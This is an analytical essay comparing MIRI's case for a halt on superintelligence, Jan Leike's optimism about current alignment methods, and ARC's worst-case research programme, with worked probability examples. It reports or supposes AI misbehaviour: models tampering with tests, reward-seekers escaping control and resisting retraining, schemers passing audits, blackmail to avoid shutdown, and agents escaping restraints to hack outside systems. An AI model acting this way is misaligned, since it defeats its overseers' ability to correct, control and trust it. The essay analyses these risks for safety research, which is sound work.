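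Two developments in 2023 persuaded MIRI to put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made the deadline look closer. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, for example, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that it had a better chance than any other plan.

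Soon afterwards, in June 2024, MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its theorists, the agent foundations team. By December, it was describing an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research, though it continued to support some alignment work. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) again called catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods.

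The fullest version of the argument is in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. It argues against spending heavily on a crash programme to solve alignment. Whoever ran the programme would have to pick out the few people with sound ideas from a crowd with strong incentives to exaggerate, to themselves as well as to regulators. They would also have to be willing to reject every proposal at first, if all of them were bad. MIRI thinks too few experts could do this.

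MIRI's argument about testing applies to worst-case research. An AI that has no chance of seizing power may behave very differently from one that has. MIRI compares testing the first kind to giving candidates power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office. A theory might in principle use observations of an AI without the chance to seize power to predict what it would do with one. But developers could test the theory under real conditions only once, and would not survive if it was wrong. This is a serious difficulty, but researchers can still test parts of the theory. For example, they can check whether ARC's methods correctly predict the behaviour of ordinary networks, and would have good reason to abandon the methods if they didn't.

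MIRI proposes a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by finding out who is doing advanced AI work, tracking the hardware, confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance how to shut it down. Governments could also use the switch in smaller emergencies, such as when AIs stuck in a loop with one another slow down the internet. MIRI hopes this will attract people who would not support a full ban.

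MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says a ban would have to last "a very long time", enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. *The Problem* says it should last at least until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely, which it suggests could take multiple generations of researchers. Even two generations of 20 years each would be ten times as long as the four-year delay that Christiano considers less likely than not.

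MIRI wants the halt to be temporary and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time to improve human intelligence first, perhaps by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. They think people with the ability of today's researchers should not attempt it. Soares adds that regulators would find it easier to judge whether a project to improve human intelligence had worked than whether an AI was safe.

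Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in a footnote to the strategy statement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading researchers and AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

One reader also objected that MIRI was reading too much into a small sample. By the reader's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original line of attack on alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. Alignment might look hopeless until someone drops a wrong concept, perhaps within ten years. Physicists in the late 19th century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, before Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary.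 The example shows that sudden progress is possible, but it was chosen because the breakthrough came. It doesn't show how often a stuck field stays stuck, and the physicists had no deadline.

Another reader, responding to the theorists' departure, asked what a pause was for if nobody used it to solve the problem. Even if the plan was to wait for cleverer people, the reader argued, they would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. This is a strong objection to dropping the research, though a small organisation might still decide that its help was needed more in support of a ban.

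MIRI's own argument about the crash programme also creates a problem for a halt. If people today can't tell a sound alignment proposal from a persuasive one, they won't gain that ability just because of a halt, and a scientific consensus at the end of it could be wrong. Enhancing human intelligence is one answer, but that is also an unfinished research project.

### Where the two camps part

The companies' researchers and MIRI agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Leike says the hard problem is aligning systems whose actions people can't understand, and that it remains unsolved. MIRI supports the same point by citing a 2023 statement in which OpenAI set up a team to find better techniques and conceded that its existing ones would not scale to superintelligence. Leike led that team and resigned the following year, complaining that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Both sides also expect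 researchers more capable than today's to finish the job. For Leike these would be a large workforce of AI systems, and for Soares and Yudkowsky they would be people with enhanced minds. Christiano, unusually, wants today's researchers to work on the hard problem now, with whatever help AI can give them.

| | Leike | MIRI | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Increasingly well aligned | Obedient only on the surface | Not aligned with human intent |
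| Current methods on superhuman AI | Many won't work the same way | Will fail | 20–30% chance of breaking down first |
| Who should solve the hard part | AI that people can still check | People, after a long halt | People now, as a backup |
| A long halt | Not part of the plan | Essential | Useful but hard to achieve |

The sharpest disagreement is about evidence. Leike considers a year of falling misbehaviour a good reason for optimism, while MIRI considers it almost no evidence about an AI that could really take over. One reader worried that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being hard, a few years of apparent progress would destroy its credibility, whether or not the progress was real. Someone defending MIRI replied that it should say what it believes, and admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't assume that nobody will solve alignment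 in time. The case for a halt therefore depends, like the case for current methods, on whether alignment will be solved in time.

The two plans also conflict, since Leike's needs more capable models to do the research and MIRI's is to prevent anyone from building them. MIRI also regards using unaligned AI to align a superintelligence as unsound. Worst-case research is compatible with either plan, but its value depends on how long any delay lasts. Suppose that a method takes ten years to develop, that a halt begins three years from now, and that AI does not speed up the work. Researchers who start today will finish before the halt ends if it lasts at least seven years, while those who wait until it begins will need it to last ten. Starting now therefore determines whether the method is ready in time only if the halt lasts between seven and ten years. For a method that takes five years, the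 range is two to five years, which is much closer to the delays that Christiano thinks possible. If the halt lasts generations, starting early would save three years and change little else.

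## Whether current methods are likely to break down

Worst-case research is insurance that won't be needed if today's training, monitoring and testing keep working all the way to broadly superhuman AI. Christiano thinks they probably can, but he also describes a specific way they might fail, starting with how developers now deal with cheating.

### How penalties could backfire

Models already take unwanted actions to complete a task or to appear to have completed it. For example, a coding model may tamper with the tests its program is failing. Developers respond by building training environments that penalise this. But the penalty applies only when the grader detects the cheating, so a model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the grader won't detect. Both score equally well in training. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the last few years of evidence have made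 undetected cheating look more likely.

Some simple algebra shows why heavier penalties don't settle the matter. Suppose that cheating earns a reward g if nobody notices and costs c if somebody does, and that q is the chance of somebody noticing. The expected gain from cheating is

(1 − q)g − qc

With g = 1 and c = 9, cheating is worthwhile on average only if q is below 10%. Raising c to 99 lowers that threshold to 1%, so the heavier penalty deters more cheating, but it also makes hiding more valuable. Each percentage point by which a model reduces q is worth (g + c)/100, which is 0.1 with the lighter penalty and 1 with the heavier one.

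A weak model can do little about q except choose when to cheat. A more capable one might escape human control altogether so that it can cheat without being penalized. Its developers would then try to detect the problem, regain control and retrain the model. A model that avoids penalties has a reason to prevent each of those steps, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. Christiano thinks that very powerful, widely deployed systems could probably stop people from ever regaining control.

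He isn't sure that more training would produce consistent reward-seekers, but he considers some of the alternatives worse. Today's models are fixated on the task in front of them, and would take over only if that helped with the task. A model with an ambitious long-term goal would want to be deployed as widely as possible, so it would do whatever made it look aligned. It could do this reliably because models already recognize when they are being evaluated. Training might produce such a goal by accident, since the training data contain many agents with long-term ambitions. The goal would improve the model's scores, so training would reinforce it, and further training might make the model smarter without correcting its goals.

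Researchers can make the same mistake by hand when they adjust their methods until something seems to work better, which Christiano calls "grad student descent". Anthropic has described a plan that carries some of this risk. Its researchers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for a rough cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again.

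Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training runs produce an aligned model, 45% produce a misaligned model that the audits catch, and 5% produce a schemer that passes. If developers retrain until a model passes, about 9% of final models (5 out of every 55) will be schemers. The audits have reduced the share of misaligned models from 50% to 9%, but repeating them won't reduce it further. That share would be higher if the changes between runs taught models to hide their misalignment, and lower if the audits that look inside the model could recognise a schemer that behaves perfectly.

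### What counts as a breakdown

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that current methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI, but he states in the same essay that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. One reader found these claims hard to reconcile and asked how methods that don't work now could have a 70–80% chance of working later.

Christiano said that methods have broken down when developers can't use them to "get competitive work out of an AI system without having it take over". A method that kept AI safe by making it much less useful would also count as broken, because the work wouldn't be competitive. By this definition current methods still work, even though models cheat and deceive, because people get useful work from those models and still have a few lines of defence against a takeover. Christiano doesn't know how long those defences will last.

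The estimate covers nearly all current research, because Christiano thinks the main types could fail together. Some researchers adjust the details of training so that models generalise better. All of this work would fail if sufficiently capable models learned to game training however developers set it up. Other researchers build monitoring and controls to stop a misaligned model from doing harm. Even people who are optimistic about these methods expect them to stop working once reviewers can't recognise a malicious action when an AI adviser they don't trust points it out, and so can't tell a real warning from a false alarm. Nobody knows when this will happen. Others try to detect misalignment. Developers who found it would still have to respond with better training and tighter controls, which may no longer help, or slow down, which becomes harder the longer it lasts.

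An AI takeover could also happen because people implement adequate methods badly. And a breakdown might not lead to a takeover, since people might find a new method or agree not to build AI they can't control. Christiano says his overall probability of a takeover is similar to his probability of a breakdown, and that this is partly a coincidence. The table sets both probabilities at 25% and shows how the takeover risk divides under different assumptions about how dangerous a breakdown would be.

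| Chance of takeover if methods break down | Takeover after a breakdown | Takeover although methods could have worked | Chance of takeover if methods could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 5 points | 7% |
| 60% | 15 points | 10 points | 13% |
| 40% | 10 points | 15 points | 20% |

If a breakdown leads to takeover less than half the time, most of the risk comes from bad implementation. Christiano calls that outcome "fairly likely", which fits the bottom row better than the top one. Because he thinks it's fairly likely, he considers it one of the main arguments against his own project. Developers could reduce this part of the risk without a new theory by pushing existing methods much harder, and a technically skilled person can start helping them now. Transformer similarly quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international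 coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring it down to 7%.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to distinguish a bad method from bad implementation. Suppose a method works only if a company spends an extra year testing each model, and its rivals won't wait. The company might call skipping those tests a failure to apply the method properly, but by Christiano's definition the method is uncompetitive. A faster race would therefore turn some implementation failures into failures of method, even if the technology stayed the same.

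### How far the two sides disagree

The reader who questioned Christiano's definition thinks 20–30% is far too low and sees no chance that any alignment technique in actual use will scale further. The reader argues that most alignment work consists of writing more training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that the resulting models act much as one would expect if their developers had trained only for economically useful abilities. Christiano replied that he counts such work as an existing technique, along with training on documents about the intended behaviour and having one model monitor another's traffic, but gives it a better chance of helping than the reader does. The reader thought the case for it very weak but accepted that success was not impossible. Neither offered a calculation, so the exchange is better evidence of how widely informed people's intuitions differ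 than of what the probability is.

Jan Leike still makes the most optimistic case for current methods from inside a company. Some theories had predicted that reinforcement learning would lead models to develop unintended goals and hide them. *Alignment is not solved* recalls that, in early results, most of the leading models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added some example data, some training prompts and synthetic data for its reward model. Beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, such misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Anthropic's best model on automated audits.

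Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is optimistic partly because he expects to notice problems in advance. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he accepted that models might generalise badly once they became powerful enough to take over. But he thinks researchers can already make step-by-step progress on the underlying problems, such as supervising systems more capable than themselves.

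Someone can think well of today's models without sharing this optimism. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want after ideal reflection, he would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about later systems. Even Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, says that alignment is improving too slowly to match the rising stakes.

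Christiano has sounded more alarmed since his return to ARC. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to Patel's summary, he also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

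That may be compatible with a 70–80% chance that existing methods can scale, though it sounds gloomier. If two approaches each had a 50% chance of working and failed independently, both would fail only 25% of the time. But Christiano expects many of these failures to be correlated, which would raise the chance of both failing above 25%. Superintelligence is also a more distant target than AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

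His alarm may come more from how soon he thinks superintelligence could arrive than from a lower opinion of the methods. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If nearly all of the 10% risk comes from that possibility, the chance of takeover given superintelligence is about 30%, close to his earlier overall figure. That chance would be higher without a slowdown, since the 10% allows for some caution. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

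### The incidents of 2026

Leike and Barak published their assessments in January and March. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI faced scrutiny over a series of incidents in which its agents had escaped their restraints and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research independently investigated one incident, in which a group of agents hacked Hugging Face. In *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel (2026) interviewed one of the investigators under a headline that called the incident perhaps "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

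Christiano sees these incidents as support for his account. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that reinforcement learning could in theory lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward. He adds that recent incidents show this is more than a theoretical possibility.

These incidents do support the early steps of the reward-seeking story, in which agents break rules to finish a task and their developers fail to notice. They are much weaker evidence about the final step, because none of these agents could stop people from regaining control. They are also weak evidence of scheming, because an agent that wanted wide deployment would have avoided a break-in that embarrassed its developer. But a competent schemer would leave no incidents, so the absence of schemers from the record is weak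 evidence that there are none.

The number of incidents is hard to interpret too. It depends on how many agents are running, how closely companies monitor them and how much they publish. A company that improved its monitoring might report more cases even if its models were behaving better.

Many of the known failures also look like the result of poor implementation. The critic of Christiano's estimate complained that companies supervised their test environments so badly that they took weeks to notice their models hacking outsiders. Closer supervision would have caught this without any advance in alignment theory. The incidents therefore raise the probability of a takeover through carelessness more than the probability that current methods can't work. That strengthens the case for improving practice at AI companies at least as much as the case for ARC.

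OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. It gives some encouragement that the tests caught the problem and that OpenAI acted on the results. But the model had come close enough to release to have a name, and the case is a clear exception to the improvement Barak had described. It is also little evidence about whether a model that would pass such tests is aligned.

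There are also signs that monitoring is getting harder. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it alarming that overseers have trouble telling what OpenAI's Astra is doing. Leike's "easy mode" lasts only while people can follow what models produce. If monitoring keeps getting harder, it could fail before models become broadly superhuman.

### What the improvements can show

Anthropic's results are good evidence that simple changes to training can remove misbehaviour that developers know how to provoke. They also count against the fear that more reinforcement learning would inevitably make models more deceptive. But a model that never misbehaves in tests could still fail on rare occasions. If it passes 10,000 independent tests without a fault, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 30,000 failures over 100 million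 real tasks. Even this limit assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests, which would not be true of a scheming model.

The results may also not hold for the next generation of models. OpenAI's models were among the best on Leike's measure at the end of 2025, but its agents caused the incidents of the following year. This may be because the agents used later models and worked on longer tasks with less supervision. A good audit score did not reliably predict how a company's agents would behave once they were more capable and less constrained.

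Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two researchers who forecast AI progress, discussed this problem at the end of November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They agreed on more than Patel had expected, but one important disagreement was about how much the apparent niceness of today's AIs reveals about future AIs that far outnumber and outthink people. More good behaviour from today's models is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because both researchers expect it.

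Researchers could run a better test by penalising cheating in one set of tasks and secretly checking for it in another, where the model has good reason to believe it is unobserved. If cheating fell equally in both sets, the model would seem to have learned not to cheat. If it fell only in the first, that would strengthen the case that the model is seeking reward. The main difficulty is making sure the model believes it is unobserved, which gets harder as models become better at recognising tests.

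Christiano should lower his estimate of the chance of a breakdown if small, easy changes to training kept preventing reward-seeking in each new generation of models. He expects a breakdown if such changes stop affecting how models generalise, so he should raise his estimate if several well-designed attempts all ended in the same gaming behaviour. The critic who sees no benefit from existing techniques should reconsider if companies that invest more in alignment had a lower rate of incidents, after adjusting for how much people use their agents and how thoroughly each company looks for incidents. Leike and Barak should worry if audit scores kept improving while serious incidents became more common per task.

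Researchers could also test for the point at which monitoring fails. They could show reviewers a mixture of harmful and harmless actions, with an AI adviser that sometimes raises false alarms, and see how often the reviewers judge correctly. Because the researchers would know which actions were harmful, they could measure how accuracy declined as the tasks got harder. If reviewers did no better than chance on work that companies were about to hand over to AI, even careful human review could no longer protect that work.

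## The Alignment Research Center's plan and its two assumptions

If reviewers can no longer judge a model's actions by looking at them, developers need another way to find out what the model would do. ARC's researchers hope to deduce it from the weights. They are relying on two assumptions: that everything surprising about a network's behaviour has an explanation, and that finding the explanation takes little more compute than training the network did. Christiano considers the first very likely and gives the second less than even odds.

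### From watching training to lowering the risk

Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, begins ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) with a simple scheme that nearly works. Developers build a catastrophe detector, C, perhaps by having a group of language models investigate each output at length. It returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. One training process then searches for a distribution of inputs, D, on which the model M fails as often as possible, while another adjusts M to fail less often. Both need to know the probability of catastrophe, which is the average value of C:

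p = 𝔼[C(M(x))], for inputs x drawn from D

If catastrophes are rare, developers can't estimate p by running the model on many inputs and counting them. Jacob Hilton of ARC, in *Low probability estimation* (2025), gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Even without a deliberate trigger, 10,000 runs without a catastrophe can't show whether the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. Developers also can't count on running C on every output after release, because C may take much longer to run than M.

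ARC would replace the counting with deduction, in four steps:

1. Watch the network's training and record structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn that record into an explanation, written in a formal language.
3. Give an estimating algorithm the weights, the explanation and a description of the inputs, and have it calculate p.
4. Train the network to lower the estimate.

ARC wants an explanation that covers the whole network and that an algorithm can use, even if it is as large and unreadable as the network itself. Most interpretability researchers want a partial explanation that people can understand.

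Neyman's main example shows how much structure can save. Suppose C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, and someone counting catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs. (These are bare minimums, since a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event altogether. But even with a hundred times as many runs, the structural method needs only 300 million.)

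This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger switched on all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A schemer could easily link the conditions this way, because all its bad actions would serve the same plan. The explanation therefore has to include the trigger, and the hard part of ARC's project is making sure that it does.

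### What ARC means by "mechanistic"

ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, meaning that the algorithm deduces them from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose M takes inputs of n bits, and a crude argument from its structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The algorithm tries a hundred inputs, and M returns 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm should return 100/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. It counts the hundred outputs it has computed and keeps the structural estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing in the structure connects them to those hundred. If M does return 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, but the algorithm may not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

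This way of treating evidence makes sense for a model that may be behaving well because it is being tested, though it would be perverse for most purposes. ARC applies the same rule to the network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the algorithm is not allowed to treat them as correlated in general. Deception would probably lie in the interactions among many harmless parts, so ARC tries to build each estimate from pieces that are simple and independent of one another.

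"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. A rough test is whether the algorithm avoids random sampling, but a mechanistic algorithm may still choose at random which parts of a network to examine, as long as it doesn't treat them as typical of the rest. Neyman says ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. That may be enough for a small group that shares those opinions, but outsiders can't yet check whether a method meets ARC's standard.

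### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP), is that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as random sampling for the same computing cost. In symbols, for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π at most a constant multiple as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

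- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²);
- 𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]];
- G is mechanistic.

M_θ is the network and the catastrophe detector combined, and x is a random input. The time limit is the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and the error limit is the average squared error those runs would give. If ε = 0.01, the estimator gets as much time as 10,000 runs would take. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, its variance is 0.25, so the typical error may be at most 0.005.

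The remaining symbol, c, is the context, in effect the question being asked. ARC added it because in the first version of the principle, the explanation could just contain the answer. Now the explanation has to be fixed before c is chosen at random, so it must describe the network well enough to help with many questions. It may still fail on questions chosen to be difficult, and the training process in the pipeline selects difficult inputs, so the guarantee does not directly cover ARC's intended use. Christiano responds that a very specific question may need some extra advice, about as long as the question itself.

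Neyman illustrates the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A crude structural argument predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose the average is 0.49 because only the first ten bits affect the output and, by chance, the circuit returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible settings. The explanation would be that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator would then check all 1,024 settings and get the exact average. If it had time to check only 512, it would do slightly better than sampling. Because of such cases, the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

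Matching sampling would not be enough for safety. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of up to ε²p. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is less than about ε². With enough time for a million runs, always returning zero would satisfy the bound for any catastrophe rarer than one in a million. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have far more structure than random ones. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim from the principle.

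The principle also says only that a suitable explanation exists. ARC's more useful version, "train and explain", adds a way to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error limit now applies on average over seeds as well as questions:

𝔼_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

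This is a worst-case claim because researchers fix the estimator first, and it then has to work for every training algorithm, even one designed with knowledge of it. E, however, can be tailored to T, and the estimator has to use E's output without checking it. ARC accepts this because the developers run E themselves. In the original version of the principle, an estimator that had to check the explanation would need about |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, which is infeasible for a network with a trillion weights.

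If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the alignment tax is 100%, which Neyman calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", though a company in a close race may disagree. The formal statement also allows the explanation to take any constant multiple of the training time, including multiples that would fail Christiano's own competitiveness test.

### Whether the explanations exist

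ARC's first assumption comes from a no-coincidence principle in mathematics, which holds that any apparently outrageous mathematical coincidence has a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests that mathematicians rely on this principle when they believe, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, there ought to be an explanation that would make this unsurprising, though it wouldn't have to be a proof. For example, mathematicians have an informal argument for why primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1.

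Neyman proposed a precise version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which take in 3n bits, output 3n bits, and never produce the same output from two different inputs. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of those inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so there should be about a million such cases. The chance of there being none would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or 1 in 10^455,000.

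In the kind of random circuit ARC has in mind, there are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to build a circuit of this size, so not one of them should have the property by luck. Yet some do. A circuit that flips every bit is an example, because an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such structure, and that someone could point it out briefly. Formally, there is a fast (polynomial-time) verification algorithm V that takes a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

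- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V can accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged, the chance that it has the property rises to about 1/e, or 37%, and V should accept that structure as a possible reason even if the property is absent. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, whatever the advice, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

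Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation beyond the fact that somebody checked them, and that mathematicians find explanations so often because they study questions likely to have them. ARC replied that it expects some coincidences to happen by luck. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so a one-in-a-hundred event will occur by chance in about ten of them. The principle applies only when a coincidence is far too unlikely for the number of possibilities to explain it, which is why ARC chose such an extreme property.

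The evidence is limited. ARC's researchers generated small circuits with the property and could see the reason immediately each time, but small circuits leave little room for an obscure reason. The Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about the existence of certain grids of 1s and −1s, points the other way. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, yet ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument and found none. They therefore have to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true.

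ARC thinks that its conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. It could still be refuted, and Neyman says a refutation might lead ARC to give up its belief that networks are explainable and change direction. If the conjecture is true, that would help ARC less than a refutation would hurt it, because the conjecture concerns circuits and allows advice that is far too long to be practical or that nobody could find.

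### Whether anyone can find them

Christiano argues for the second assumption by analogy. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Training now uses gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, to discover much more complicated patterns, so a search using gradient descent might also be able to explain them. He calls this a bold hypothesis about how the effort needed to explain patterns grows compared with the effort needed to discover them.

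In mathematics, though, explanations have often come long after the discovery, and the mathematicians who worked on them were free to put in more work than the discovery had taken. ARC's plan requires that explaining a network take a similar amount of work to training it, even when the network has trillions of weights. So far, even very small networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which ARC offers as challenging tests for anyone trying to explain a network completely.

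Christiano also estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If, for illustration, his odds were 90% for the first assumption and 40% for the second, both would hold 36% of the time. His 10% estimate would then imply that ARC finishes before the deadline in a little over a quarter of those cases. A critic who gave the second assumption a 4% chance, and changed nothing else, would put the overall chance at 1%.

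Researchers also don't know what form the explanations should take. ARC's best guess is a kind of compression, because a string with a pattern has a shorter description than a random one. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, has an extremely short description: the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. Anyone could reproduce its weights from these, but only by repeating the whole training run. With a longer description, they might be able to do it faster. ARC suggests that the explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to produce the weights from.

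Mike Winer, who wrote that overview for ARC in 2026, says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Why ARC would watch the training

Cryptography gives a strong reason to think that nobody could always find the explanation in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. A neural network is also a program, and ARC concedes that its standard methods would be hopeless in the worst case if someone scrambled a network's weights this way.

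ARC's answer is to build the explanation during training, using an algorithm that follows each step and adds whatever the network has just learned. Scrambling a program similarly starts with the original, so an observer who watched the whole process would know what the scrambled version hid. Suppose the network learns that some chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. The explanation would also contain that fact, so a plan to use those chemicals should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no human chemist knew they were harmful. Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, and Winer says that is very loosely correct.

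The same idea helps when misbehaviour arises by chance. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one that happens to misbehave unusually often. Nothing in the final weights would explain the misbehaviour, but someone who had watched the search would know that the algorithm had selected for it.

This makes ARC's plan harder to adopt. A company couldn't apply it to a model it had already trained or had downloaded from somebody else. David Matolcsi, a theorist who worked at ARC until January 2025, imagines ARC arriving at a company that is still building on a base model from 2024. ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch. That would cost much more than the 100% tax in Neyman's calculation, unless the company was about to train a new model anyway.

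### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's answers

Matolcsi left because he had become very sceptical of the plan, and he gives the ambitious version roughly no chance of working. In 2025 he wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, and ARC promoted the series on its blog. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answers had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, though not necessarily more comforting.

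Matolcsi worried most about brute facts, which an explanation has to take for granted. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains why they do. But an explanation that may also take for granted that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to will be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could separate the facts an explanation may assume from the ones it has to explain.

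Christiano answered that ARC no longer takes any fact about a computation for granted. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to deduce that figure from the program more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would take only facts about the data for granted, and would look for the simplest ones that fit. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a network, but the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the world.

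ARC treats data and networks differently because training has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the world from samples, though deduction can still reduce the error. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 1, and someone wants the average of x² from T samples. Squaring the samples and averaging them gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Using the samples only to estimate the mean, then deducing the average of x² from that estimate and the known variance, gives about 4/T. ARC makes an exception for poisoned data, which could be a large exception if other AI systems produce much of what a model reads.

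This is a good answer to the objection as Matolcsi stated it, but ARC now has to explain every computation inside the network. Christiano accepts that this makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. He says ARC could test its treatment of data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do.

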